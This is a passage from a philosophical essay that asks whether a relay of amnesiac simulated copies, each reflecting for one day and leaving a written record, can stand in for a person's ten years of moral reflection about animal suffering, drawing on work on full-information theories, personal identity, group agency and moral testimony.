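Rosati did not think the adviser had to be the same person in the ordinary sense. In Shemmer's account, she allowed that we can accept the adviser's authority as long as the adviser speaks to the concerns that made us look for a wider view. She still worried that becoming fully informed changes someone so much that we can't be sure they haven't picked up repugnant traits.

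That is a much better test than closeness, and a relay doesn't automatically pass it. The woman may want ten years of reflection partly to outgrow her bias towards cute animals, which every fresh copy still has. A single thinker who loses that bias over ten years addresses the woman's concern, even though the thinker has changed. Beaulieu (1997), in a thesis replying to Rosati, argued that a full-information theory can count a person's ideals about what sort of person to be as part of her existing motivation. If he is right, some changes of character fulfil desires the original already has, and preventing them doesn't make the adviser more faithful to her.

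Whether the woman would accept a changed adviser is partly an empirical question, as Norlin observed about Rosati's argument. In her case, the copies could help answer it, since each could read what a simulated ten-year thinker concluded and report whether she would defer to it.

Rosati's second argument is that a fully informed adviser is impossible. Someone who chooses a life of sympathetic attention to others over a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities she will have, whereas her tastes will be the same whether she eats liquorice ice cream or peach. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

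Norlin was not persuaded that Rosati had shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also noted that her argument applies only to theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead define a person's good as what she would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and he thought Rosati might accept that. A relay is a limited-information method of this sort. Each copy has a definite personality, with the usual blind spots, and can prefer one thing to another. The limit is severe, though, since the original is surely capable of knowing more than she can take in during one day.

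### Repetition and first days

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) granted that tying a person's good to her own motivations is very attractive, but he too attacked the theories. One of his criticisms, as Campbell reports it, is that how many times someone has an experience affects her reaction to it. She may become bored, bitter or indifferent, and then it is unclear which reaction should count.

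Campbell replies that amnesia makes every repetition exactly like the first. He considers the objection that people tire of vanilla ice cream even when it tastes the same each time. He answers that someone who has tired of it enjoys it less while eating it, so she isn't having the same experience again. An adviser who has forgotten the earlier servings will enjoy each one as much as the first.

A relay can also give each experience to a copy who hasn't had the earlier ones, which is an advantage over continuous reflection. Someone who reflects continuously for ten years may feel very little by her thirtieth visit to a slaughterhouse. Thirty copies could each make a first visit with the same mood and expectations, and the relay's designer could vary what each one sees.

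But in Sobel's model the forgetting comes at the end of a life. If A+ spends ten years working in a slaughterhouse, part of what she learns about that life is how it feels to get used to it. In a relay the forgetting comes every night, so the copies can have thousands of first days but never a tenth year. A first reaction may be more reliable than a later one, if the slaughterman has gone numb and the first-day visitor sees clearly. It may also be less reliable, if the visitor is squeamish about blood and the slaughterman has learned to tell which animals are suffering. The woman would have to settle that before she knew how much weight to give a first reaction, and no copy has the longer experience to compare it with. Longer episodes would help, but they would bring back some of the drift that short ones prevent.

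### Comparing what the assessors found

When the amnesia Sobel describes ends, one subject remembers every life and can compare them. No copy in a relay ever remembers all the days, since even the last copy has lived through only one and knows about the other 3,649 from the record.

A designer could add a final stage in which one more copy receives the memories of all the others. That copy would suddenly remember ten years of days that all began on the same morning, so Sobel's worries about recollection and madness would fully apply to her. She would also probably be no closer to the original than the ten-year thinker, who at least had time to get used to each change.

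The judge may not need such memories. In the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky pointed out that if he were a heroin addict he would think heroin a great idea, but he would not want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He preferred an extrapolation that uses his present values to judge possible future experiences, without adopting the desires those experiences would produce. A relay's last copy could judge in this way, since she still has the original's values. But the same rule might also lead her to discount what someone learns by living among animals for years, and it gives her no way to distinguish that from addiction. The commenter conceded that he had moved Sobel's problem elsewhere more than he had dealt with it.

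Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament instead, an idea they take from Bostrom. An AI simulates versions of a person from various starting times and along various paths of development, and some of these versions vote and trade with one another. None of them needs amnesia. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that if most paths led to madness, a parliament chosen at random might be mostly mad. They think the method may be inadequate as a definition of a person's good but more plausible as a way for an AI to learn about it, where some error is tolerable. QACI uses its relay as a definition, so this defense doesn't apply to it. The relay's copies are also all the same age and all woke up in the same mood, so a vote among them would leave out most of the variety that a parliament is supposed to represent.

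Sobel later became more hopeful about comparing lives two at a time. Ben Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, reports that Sobel no longer thinks his kind of theory clearly requires anyone to hold so much experience in a single consciousness. A series of pairwise comparisons might be enough, even if some options were never compared directly with each other. Bramble doubted that anyone could build a reasonably detailed ranking of lives this way.

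Campbell had already worked out a scoring rule for pairs. The judge compares each life with every other, and a life earns two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose she can't tell whether X or Y is better, or whether Y or Z is, but is sure that X is better than Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, so the rule ranks the three lives even though her verdicts on the pairs aren't transitive.

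A relay could run a contest of this kind with short experiences, but not with whole lives, which are too long for one copy's episode. One copy might spend the morning with an injured pig and the afternoon with an injured child, and another could take them in the reverse order to check whether order affects the judgment. All the copies would apply the same standards, since they start from the same state. If each copy judged one pair a day, 3,650 episodes would be enough to compare every pair among 85 experiences once.

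The copies would also have a harder job than Campbell's judges, who only have to say which life *feels* more satisfying. Campbell expects any competent judges to agree, because how satisfying a life was is already a fact about the experience. He accepts that Railton's advisers could disagree, since they must say what is worth wanting. The woman's copies are in the same position. A copy may find it much more upsetting to watch the child than the pig without having decided how much more the child's pain matters.

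Campbell also considers an adviser who is obtuse whenever she wakes up between lives, and so can't appreciate the lives she remembers. He answers that living through so many other perspectives would gradually make her less obtuse. That can't happen in a relay, because no copy lives through more than one day.

The last possibility is to avoid comparing lives. Bramble reports that in the 2016 book Sobel considers theories that score a life by how fully it satisfies the preferences the person has within it, say 74 percent, regardless of her other possible lives. In a relay, each copy would score her own day, and the last copy would only have to read the scores. Bramble objects that a preference about how one's own life is going can hardly be well informed if one knows little about the alternatives. The same objection applies to a copy who scores the pig's suffering without ever having seen a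 child in similar pain.

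## Whether the copies make up one deliberator

Someone who thinks about a question for ten years can usually call the answer her own. If she settled one point in the second year and another in the seventh, she may combine them in the tenth even if she has forgotten how she settled the first. The relay's last copy also draws on ten years of work, but she did only one day of it herself. It would be easier to treat the last copy's answer as the woman's considered view if all 3,650 episodes were the work of one thinker.

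### A chain of days and a star of copies

John Locke thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* recounts Thomas Reid's objection. A boy steals apples, captures an enemy flag as an officer of forty, and is a retired general at eighty. The officer remembers stealing the apples, and the general remembers capturing the flag but not stealing the apples. On Locke's account, the general therefore both is and isn't the same person as the boy.

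The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this contradiction by separating connectedness from continuity. The general has no direct memory of the orchard, but by Parfit's (1973) definition he still has continuity of memory with the boy if, on every day in between, he remembered the day before. Each stage in the chain must be strongly connected to the next, which requires at least half as many direct links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next.

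Continuous reflection produces such a chain, and after ten years the thinker is in the general's position. The relay's days are arranged more like a star, with each copy one day away from the saved state at the centre. The last copy is like a general who remembers the orchard perfectly but knows about the battle only from a report.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose each day of reflection preserves 99.9 percent of a person's remaining direct links to her original self. After 3,650 days, the ten-year thinker keeps 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6 percent, of her direct links to the original. She falls below half, and so stops being strongly connected to the original, after about 693 days. Each copy in the relay reflects for only one day, so she keeps 99.9 percent of her links.

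The 2.6 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the ten-year thinker kept 99.99 percent of her links each day, she would still have 69 percent of them at the end. Real minds also don't fade evenly. If half of her links never faded, perhaps those of language and basic temperament, and the other half faded at 0.1 percent a day, she would keep about 51 percent. But on any of these assumptions, the copies stay much closer to the original than she does.

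The last copy closely resembles copy 3,649, but only because both started from the same saved state. If she carries out something copy 3,649 intended, she does so because she read about it in the record.

Parfit's best-known thought experiment has the same structure. A surgeon transplants half of a man's brain into each of his two brothers, and both survivors wake up with his memories, character and plans. They can't both be him, since they are two people. But Parfit thought this would be about as good for the man as ordinary survival, because each survivor has everything that matters in surviving except being the only one. By that standard, each copy can speak for the woman about as well as she could speak for herself tonight. But the copies, like the brothers, are linked to the original person and not to one another. So Parfit's view supports 3,650 separate claims to speak for her, each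 based on one day's thought. It doesn't support a combined claim based on ten years of thought.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, also described a case that seems to give more support to treating the relay as one deliberator. He has fifteen minutes left in a physics exam and sees two ways to tackle the last question. By raising an eyebrow, he disconnects the two halves of his brain. He works on one calculation with each hand for ten minutes, then reunites his mind and writes out the better result. Meanwhile, neither stream of thought is aware of the other. To check on the other calculation, he has to look at his other hand, much as he might look at a neighbour's desk. Parfit found it hard to believe that three people sat this exam, two of whom lived for ten minutes.

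The copies divide their work in a similar way. However, it seems natural to count the exam-taker as one person because his division is brief and he later remembers doing both calculations. The relay's division lasts for thousands of episodes and ends with a copy who remembers only one of them. Parfit himself thought that "one person with a divided mind" and "two people sharing a body" could be two descriptions of the same outcome. If he was right, then once we know what each copy remembers and reads, there is no further fact about whether they are one person. The remaining question is which of these links a considered view requires.

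Counting links doesn't answer that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit's view allows someone to care less about her much later self because the direct links are much weaker. The woman might likewise give little weight to the opinions of someone who has kept 2.6 percent of those links. But, as with Rosati's changed advisers, she may have wanted to lose some of them, such as her bias towards cute animals. The relay stays closer to the original but grows less, and the calculation counts all growth as loss.

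### Choosing and planning as one person

Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), replied to Parfit that a person's unity is practical, and that someone is one continuing person because she has one life to lead. Korsgaard was willing to grant that no deep fact connects a person to whoever will have her experiences next year. But a person has only one body to act with. If the two halves of her brain send conflicting signals to her limbs, neither half can accomplish anything until the conflict is resolved. To deliberate, she also has to choose between her desires for reasons she regards as her own, rather than wait to see which desire wins. And much of what she chooses, such as a career or a friendship, takes years and makes sense only if she expects to carry it on.

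This kind of unity doesn't require one continuous body. Korsgaard considered Thomas Nagel's imaginary "series-person", whom a machine replicates in new matter every year after the age of thirty. She thought a series-person would be a person, because it could carry out unified plans and have lasting relationships. She did not think that many copies alive at once would make up one person, because they would not necessarily lead a common life.

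The relay falls between these cases. Its copies live one after another and work on one project. But a series-person keeps the effects of the past year when their matter is replaced, whereas each copy in the relay starts from the same morning in the original person's life. The copies can therefore hardly be said to share a life. If copy 40 makes a friend, for example, copy 41 will not remember that person.

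The copies also lack anything like the shared body that forces the halves of a brain to agree. A copy who disagrees with her predecessors can overwrite their work, and they aren't there to object. Korsgaard, in her comparison with politics, distinguished a nation, whose people share a history and traditions, from a state, which also has a constitution and an accepted way to reach decisions. The copies start out as something like a nation, since they share their whole past up to this morning. To become a state, they would need rules about which findings are binding, who may reopen them and on what grounds. Under QACI, whichever copy is awake decides nearly all of this.

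Korsgaard's account also changes how much the 2.6 percent matters. She gave more weight to beliefs and desires a person has arrived at or endorsed than to those that have persisted unexamined. She held that someone can change drastically and remain the same person if she makes the change herself. So the ten-year thinker is still the same agent if she gave up most of her opinions about animals for reasons that convinced her. She may not be if loneliness wore them down, although Korsgaard did not try to settle how to classify changes that follow tragedy or trauma. Much of the copies' 99.9 percent consists of opinions that survived because nobody had time to examine them. A copy can make a conclusion in the file her own by thinking it through and accepting it, but she has one day to do so.

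Some philosophers doubt that practical needs can establish this much. In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) argues against Kantian replies to Parfit that appeal to the standpoint of someone who has to deliberate. Even if Korsgaard's reply succeeds, it gives weaker support for treating a relay as one deliberator than for treating an ordinary person as one, because a copy can get through her day's deliberation without regarding the other copies' choices as hers.

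The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a more detailed account of what has to connect the days. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) argues that someone can govern herself on every day and still fail to do so over time. He uses Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or fight with the Free French, and who finds that neither value outweighs the other. If he decides to stay and later switches to fighting, he acts on something he values both times, but he has shuffled between plans without carrying one through. The copies could do the same. Suppose copy 10 sees an equally strong case for measuring suffering by its intensity and for measuring it by how much of an animal's life it spoils. She chooses intensity. Copy 11 reconsiders and chooses spoiled lives, and copy 12 switches back. All three have acted on the woman's values, but the relay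 has made no progress on the question.

Bratman compares a person who follows a plan through with people who act together. In both cases, the intentions refer to one another. Each party intends the result to come about partly through the others' intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together. The parties also correctly believe that these intentions depend on one another and will lead to success if they last, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Because a person's earlier self can influence her later self but not the reverse, Bratman suggests that people who build a cathedral over several generations are a closer parallel than people who work side by side.

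A relay can meet most of these conditions. If the original decided to run it before anyone saved her state, every copy wakes up remembering that decision and intending to do her part. More specific plans, such as finishing with fish before turning to insects, exist only in the record. Bratman allows that someone who keeps her overall plan but drops a sub-plan she could have kept still governs herself over time, though to a lesser extent.

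But a cathedral's builders are not one agent. Bratman assumes that an ordinary person is a single agent and compares her to the builders to explain how her actions at different times fit together. Copies who met his conditions would be acting together, but they could do so even if they were 3,650 different people.

Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, thinks Bratman's approach favours earlier decisions too much where the reasons don't settle a choice. In his view, sticking to a decision is valuable because time for thought is short. Someone with a stable outlook who could deliberate instantly with full information could work out afresh each day what to do. Other people keep intentions as summaries of past reasoning, and it is irrational for them to drop an intention while they are short of time and still think it well supported. A copy with one day is certainly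 short of time, but Ferrero's requirement applies only to intentions a person still has. Someone who has forgotten an intention isn't irrational if she fails to take it up again. Copy 11 never had copy 10's intention, only a note about it. A relay therefore has to rely on an instruction to respect earlier decisions, whereas the ten-year thinker can rely on having already made up her mind.

### Whether it matters who had the earlier thoughts

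Philosophers such as Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss deny that rationality requires this sort of unity over time. On their view, *time-slice rationality*, we should assess a person's beliefs at a given moment by her state at that moment. Her past beliefs have no special authority over what she should believe now. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden imagines a physicist called Fickle Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times between breakfast and tea without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference can hold just as many opposing views without seeming so. Hedden explains this by the fact that the physicists have different evidence while Frank has the same evidence all day, and not by the fact that Frank is one person and the physicists are many.

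Hedden bases one of his arguments on a case very like the relay. A machine in New York scans a woman called Pre, vaporises her, and then creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is Pre. Hedden points out that we can work out what Lefty ought to believe without settling that, because we only need to know what evidence Lefty has.

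If Hedden is right, the last copy can have a well-founded view about pigs whether or not she and the other copies are one thinker. She should weigh the file as she would weigh evidence from anyone equally careful. If copies 12 and 30 both endorse an argument, but copy 30 learned it from copy 12's notes, the second endorsement adds little. Hedden also thinks people should defer to anyone they take to be rational and to have strictly more evidence than they do. When a copy has just read the file and done no work of her own, her immediate predecessor often fits that description, because the predecessor had read the same file and also lived through a day that it only partly describes. The forum post *Person moments make sense of anthropics* similarly treats a past self's degrees of belief as one more source of information, even after forced memory loss.

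One reply to this view starts from an example about Shangri La. The guardians toss a coin to decide whether you travel by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they wait until you reach the gate and then replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains and keep your real memory. Hedden thinks that once inside you should be only 50 percent confident that you came that way, since you would have the same apparent memory either way. Weatherson (2020), in *Memory, belief and time*, uses a variant of the example to argue that a person can retain facts about the past as evidence, so she doesn't always have to infer them from how things seem now. If Weatherson is right, continuous reflection has an advantage, because the ten-year thinker can reason from something she learned in the third year and has retained. A copy has retained nothing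 from earlier episodes, so it must begin from the fact that the file contains certain words.

Hedden's view also fits beliefs better than values. He assumes that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence in any claim, but he doubts that anything similar holds for preferences. Rationality doesn't require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. If how much a pig's pain matters is a fact on which the evidence supports one answer, rational copies with the same evidence should agree, but so should rational strangers, and it is unclear why the thinkers need to be copies of this woman. If it is closer to a preference, two copies could give the pain different weights without either making a mistake, and having more evidence would not make one copy an authority on what the other should value.

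Hedden also accepts that a relay can be certain to lose money even when each copy accepts only bets she considers fair, which should worry anyone who relies on one. Suppose copy 1 thinks that a claim E is 50 percent likely, and that another claim H is 75 percent likely if E is true. She takes two bets that seem fair to her, plus one cent for taking them. If E turns out to be true, copy 2, who now thinks H is only 65 percent likely, takes a third bet on the same terms. A bookmaker can choose the stakes so that the bets lose five dollars in total whatever happens. Philosophers normally use such cases to argue that a person's beliefs must fit together over time. Hedden instead compares this one to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose rationally but end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The woman still loses the five dollars, though the comparison may show that her copies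 aren't irrational.

### The relay as a group

A series of sensible judgments can also add up to a conclusion that nobody who made them accepts. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this problem the *discursive dilemma* and gives the example of three employees who must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the measure would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though every premise has a two-to-one majority. If they vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, they will adopt a plan they all oppose.

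Pettit points out that the votes can be years apart. A group that decides issues at different times will eventually face a question whose answer follows from its earlier decisions, whatever its members now think. A relay that builds on its record faces such questions almost every day.

In an invented example, the copies have agreed that a fish's pain counts as much as a pig's if fish feel pain as intensely as pigs do and if intensity alone determines how much a pain matters. The original doubts both premises. Copy 200 spends her day on fish biology, changes her mind about the first premise and marks it as settled. Copy 900 spends hers on ethics and does the same for the second. Copy 901 opens the file, finds both premises marked as settled and concludes that a fish's pain counts as much as a pig's. The table shows the view each copy would hold if she judged everything for herself that day.

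| | Fish feel pain as intensely as pigs | Only intensity matters | A fish's pain counts as much as a pig's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 200 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 900 | No | Yes | No |
| Copy 901 | No | No | No |
| Record | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The copies disagree because each wakes up with both of the original's doubts and has time to overcome only one. If no copy can overcome both in a day, none will ever accept the conclusion on her own judgment. The ten-year thinker could accept it, because she could change her mind about fish in one year and about intensity in another and keep both changes. So the record may contain exactly what she would have concluded, even though no copy accepts it, except perhaps on trust.

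Letting several copies vote on each premise would help a little. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if majorities accept two premises, at least one copy accepts both. With three premises, there may be no copy that accepts all three, as the employees' case shows.

The problem can arise even if all the copies agree. Suppose they mark a premise as settled once they are at least 75 percent confident of it, and every copy is 80 percent confident of each of two independent premises. The copies enter both in the file as settled. But each copy is only 64 percent confident that both are true, so by her own standard she shouldn't accept a conclusion that needs both.

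Pettit argues that a group can't be sure of both following its members' views on every question and keeping its own views consistent. He and Christian List published an impossibility theorem on the subject in 2002. A group that chooses consistency can either accept the conclusion or reject one of the premises. Rejecting a premise is dangerous in a relay because every copy wakes up with the original's doubts at full strength. If copy 901 may strike out a premise because the conclusion seems absurd to her, the relay will tend to lose the conclusions for which the woman most needed the ten years, since those are the ones that would have seemed absurd to her this morning.

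If copy 901 has to abide by the settled premises, the relay reasons more like a single agent. Pettit thinks that groups which hold themselves to their past judgments this way really are agents, with minds that can differ sharply from their members' minds. But then the deliberator is an institution, like a court, which can reach a well-reasoned ruling that none of its judges would have reached alone. People may have good reason to follow such a ruling, but reflective endorsement requires a person who has considered the reasons and approves. For the relay to include such a person, the designer would have to make the episodes long enough, or the arguments short enough, for a single copy to change her mind about both fish and intensity before midnight.

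## Whether a conviction can be handed over in a written record

One copy can change her mind about both fish and intensity before midnight only if earlier copies have saved her most of the work. How much work they save her depends on what they write down. Suppose copy 2,000 ends her day convinced that a pig's pain counts for a fifth as much as the same pain in a child. She can leave copy 2,001 the conclusion alone, the arguments for it, a series of exercises meant to lead the reader to see it for herself, or an account of how she changed her mind.

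### Four things to leave in the file

The verdict can be written in one line. If copy 2,001 accepts the number because it is in the record, she can answer any question that needs only the number. But she can't extend it to a new case, such as a rat's pain, because she doesn't know whether copy 2,000 discounted the pig's pain for being duller than a child's or because a child's pain does more damage to the life that follows.

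Suppose the record contains eight pages of arguments that compare pigs' nerves and behaviour with children's, claim that a pig can't dread next week's pain, and conclude that dread accounts for most of the difference in how much their pain matters. Copy 2,001 can test each step. She may notice that the argument would also make a newborn baby's pain matter less, and either repair it or drop it. If she still accepts the conclusion that night, she holds it for reasons she understands, as people do with views they take from a good book. But the arguments leave something out if copy 2,000 was moved partly by the sound a sow made, because she can mention the sound in the record but copy 2,001 hasn't heard it.

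A written record may be able to pass on a conviction by giving the reader a course of exercises. Copy 2,000 might tell copy 2,001 to watch an hour of silent film from a pig farm, list every movement she would call pain in a child, watch again with sound, then sit with a sow until it falls asleep, and only then look at the estimate. If she also arrives at a fifth, she has seen for herself what the writer saw. But a course that took copy 2,000 a day will probably take copy 2,001 most of a day as well, which leaves little time for the next question. It is also hard to tell whether the exercises reveal something to the reader or merely sway her, since adding sad music to the film would change her estimate too.

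The writer might describe the change by saying, "At noon I still thought the screaming was a reflex. By four I couldn't think that any more, and nothing I read in between explains it." This is a fact about the writer, but because both women started the day in the same state, it is also strong evidence of what the same afternoon would do to the reader. Reading about the afternoon doesn't have that effect on her, though. She can believe that living through it would lead her to give a pig's pain more weight, and still give it the same weight she did that morning.

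A sensible copy would leave all four. But no copy can work through ten years of arguments and exercises in a day, so most of what she uses will be conclusions she hasn't worked through herself.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

We take other people's word for most of what we believe, but many philosophers find it odd to do so about right and wrong. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives an example. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat, but it occurs to her that eating it may be wrong. Instead of thinking the matter through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it. Copy 2,001 does much the same when she takes "a fifth" from the file.

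Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several things that might be wrong with this: that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, that testimony can't transmit it, and that relying on testimony damages one's character. Hills herself objects that Eleanor lacks *moral understanding*, a grasp of why eating meat is wrong. Someone who has it can explain the point in her own words and work out what follows in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. Copy 2,001 failed that test when she had nothing to say about the rat.

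Philip Nickel raised a related doubt in 2001. He argued that morality asks us to act from a recognition of what makes an action right, so a person who does the right thing on somebody's say-so falls short even if she does it reliably. Sarah McGrath argues that if there are deep moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem as sensible as deferring to a chemist. It doesn't, and she thinks this is a puzzle for people who believe in such facts. She also observed that moral experts are hard to identify, because we can't check a moral judgement the way we check a forecast against the next day's weather. A relay makes this problem worse, because a copy can check her predecessors only by the same judgement they used.

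Even defenders of deference usually accept that there is an objection to answer. Sreenivasen (2023) describes a consensus that accepting moral advice carries a "toxic stain", which some philosophers think other considerations can outweigh. In *Second-hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), Karen Jones described a case where they clearly do. Peter often can't see why the women he shares a house with find an applicant sexist or racist. He has good evidence that they notice things he misses, so he should take their word for it. Paulina Sliwa (2012) pointed out that people often ask for moral advice and are sensible to do so, for instance when they suspect their own interests are distorting their judgement. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but denies that anyone would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony.

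The defenders seem to be right about what copy 2,001 should do. She has one day, and she would be foolish to throw away the work of two thousand others because she can't redo it. Robert Hopkins, on the other side of the debate, also allows people to defer when they can't do better by themselves.

But even if the copy should rely on the verdict, that doesn't make it her considered view, because in deferring she hasn't considered the reasons. Peter is also better placed than she is, because after a year in the house he may start to notice what the women notice, and then he would no longer need to take their word.

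One proposed remedy is to make testimony less one-sided. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperation can produce moral understanding. A listener who doesn't follow can ordinarily ask the speaker to explain, but copy 2,001 can't ask copy 2,000, who stopped at midnight. The designer could partly fix this by rerunning copy 2,000's day with the same file and adding copy 2,001's question at the end. The rerun copy should reach nearly the same conclusion and could then explain it. Each exchange requires an extra episode, and the explanation still has to fit into the rest of copy 2,001's day.

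### Whether a copy's word is more like memory

One might argue that copy 2,001 is trusting herself rather than deferring to someone else, much as the ten-year thinker, in her seventh year, trusts what she worked out in her second.

The philosopher Tyler Burge came close to a theory that would support this. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on earlier lines without considering whether her memory is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that he calls this *purely preservative memory*. It keeps a claim available for later use together with its warrant, which is whatever gives the person a right to believe it. Burge thought that being told something works in a similar way. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (Christensen and Kornblith, 1997) quotes his comparison between hearing words, which lets a claim pass from one mind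 to another, and memory, which carries it from one time to another. He also argued that we are entitled to accept what people tell us without first proving that they are reliable, as long as nothing counts against it.

On this view, copy 2,001 can rely on "a fifth" without first investigating copy 2,000. But she could rely on a stranger's figure on the same basis, so the entitlement doesn't make the view hers. Burge's theory also counts against the relay, because he held that reasoning over time works only if memory marks the earlier steps as the reasoner's own. Without that mark, a reasoner would have to acquire the warrant for a step again each time she used it. Copy 2,001 doesn't remember taking any of the steps in the file, so on Burge's account she is starting a new piece of reasoning from things she has read.

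In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett rejects the comparison between memory and testimony altogether. A detective concludes from some clues that Professor Plum is the murderer, and later reports this to the chief of police without thinking about the clues. The clues are still the detective's reasons for believing it, while the chief's reason is that the detective said so. Years later the detective has forgotten the case, finds his old diary and reads that it was Plum. Barnett thinks he is now in the same position as the chief, although he wrote the diary himself. Copy 2,001 is even further from remembering, because she has never believed anything about a fifth, whereas the detective did once believe that Plum was guilty.

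Suppose, Barnett says, that the detective reads two conclusions in his diary without the reasons for them, and that he reached one for good reasons and the other for bad ones. He can't justifiably believe one and doubt the other, because nothing he has read distinguishes them. Someone who remembers both conclusions, and still has the reasons somewhere in her memory, can be justified in keeping the first but not the second, and she can find out which is which by thinking again.

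Suppose the file lists 100 settled findings, 20 of which rest on bad arguments, and copy 2,001 sees only the list. She can't tell which findings are sound, so she can only accept or reject them all. If a copy could recheck four findings a day, 25 copies could go through the list. The next copy would have a better list, but she would still be taking it on trust.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. Barnett doubts that claim, but he concedes that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the reasons it stores can be Otto's reasons. Copy 2,001's file seems harder to count as part of her mind, because Otto has relied on his notebook for so long that he uses it without thinking, while she first saw her file this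 morning and may need all morning to find her way around it.

Memory is still an imperfect record. Christensen and Kornblith criticise the idea that it works like a hall of records, storing each belief and returning it unchanged. Psychologists have found that people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, using whatever else they believe. In one of the paper's examples, Sam learned for good reasons that the Vikings reached America before Columbus, but he has forgotten those reasons. He still remembers the fact only because it fits with a lot of nonsense about Vikings that he got from a crackpot's book. Christensen and Kornblith conclude that Sam's belief is no longer justified, although it is true and he first formed it properly.

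Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, challenges the widely accepted principle that memory keeps a belief justified, partly with evidence from psychology. *Is Memory Preservation?* casts doubt on the view that memory simply passes a claim along unaltered. If the critics are right, the ten-year thinker could be in Sam's position, having had a good argument about pigs in her second year but holding the conclusion in her tenth only because it suits her neighbours' sentimental opinions. A file is a much more faithful record than any memory, since what copy 2,000 wrote stays there word for word unless a later copy changes it. The relay is therefore better at keeping the reasons, although the ten-year thinker is better at keeping them as her own.

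### What people keep when they forget their reasons

Ordinary people also hold moral convictions whose reasons they have forgotten. Someone who gave up pork at nineteen after reading a book may remember nothing about the book at forty, but nobody would normally say her view of pork is no longer her own. If the relay's last copy can't claim a conviction because she doesn't know the reasons for it, then neither can most people or the ten-year thinker.

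Doyle (2020), in *Remembering what is right*, gives a reason to think that the forgetter has a problem too. In one example, you are reaching for a steak in a supermarket when it occurs to you that eating meat is wrong. You don't remember how you came to think so, no reasons come to mind, and you have no particular feeling about it, but you put the steak back. Doyle finds this objectionable in the same way as taking a stranger's word, and concludes that relying on yourself isn't enough. In another example, a man is bored with his children's dog and wonders whether he may have it put down. He reasons that if this were all right, people would do it often and he would have heard about it, so it is probably wrong. He has relied only on his own thinking, but something is still badly wrong with how he reached his conclusion. A copy who argues that a fifth must be right because hundreds of copies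 have read it and nobody has changed it is reasoning like the man with the dog.

If Doyle is right, the two methods are equally imperfect when the ten-year thinker remembers only her conclusion, so the objection from missing reasons is no ground for preferring her. But his example is unusual because the person in the supermarket feels nothing, while most people who have forgotten their reasons still feel something.

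The philosopher Gilbert Ryle noticed that it sounds ridiculous to say you once learned the difference between right and wrong but have forgotten it. He explained that knowing the difference includes caring about it, so a person who stops caring hasn't merely forgotten something. Doyle defends a weaker version, on which a belief with moral content can exist without any motivation but wouldn't count as a moral belief in the full sense. Similarly, we wouldn't call the Earth a planet if it orbited no star. On this view, the shopper has the right proposition in mind but lacks what we normally mean by a moral conviction.

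Others explain Ryle's puzzle differently. McGrath (2019), in *Moral Knowledge*, argues that people can lose moral knowledge in the same ways as other knowledge, including by forgetting it. Adam Bugeja (2016) took the oddity as a sign that moral judgements aren't ordinary beliefs, which would explain why we don't memorise or forget them as we do dates. *The Puzzle of Moral Memory* amends Bugeja's account, argues that people who think moral judgements *are* beliefs can give a similar one, and presents a counterexample to both. It favours an explanation based on the link between moral attitudes and a person's character.

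The case of the relay doesn't depend on how this is settled, only on the fact that moral views usually come with feelings and habits that can outlast the reasons for them. The woman who gave up pork at nineteen may have forgotten the argument by forty, but the smell of bacon still bothers her, she reads the labels on sausages, and she quickly sees the point when somebody mentions battery hens. She acquired these responses along with the conviction, and the ten-year thinker would acquire something like them too. Copy 2,001 inherits none of them. She wakes up liking bacon as much as the original does, and she still likes it after reading that a pig's pain counts for a fifth.

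So the appeal to ordinary forgetting answers Hills's complaint better than it answers Ryle's. It still partly answers Ryle's, since Doyle accepts that remembering a moral fact can revive the feelings that go with it, and reading a line in a file might do something similar. The original already minds when pigs suffer, so a verdict that only refines that concern could move her within minutes, but a verdict about insects, for which she feels nothing, probably wouldn't.

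### Changes that writing doesn't carry

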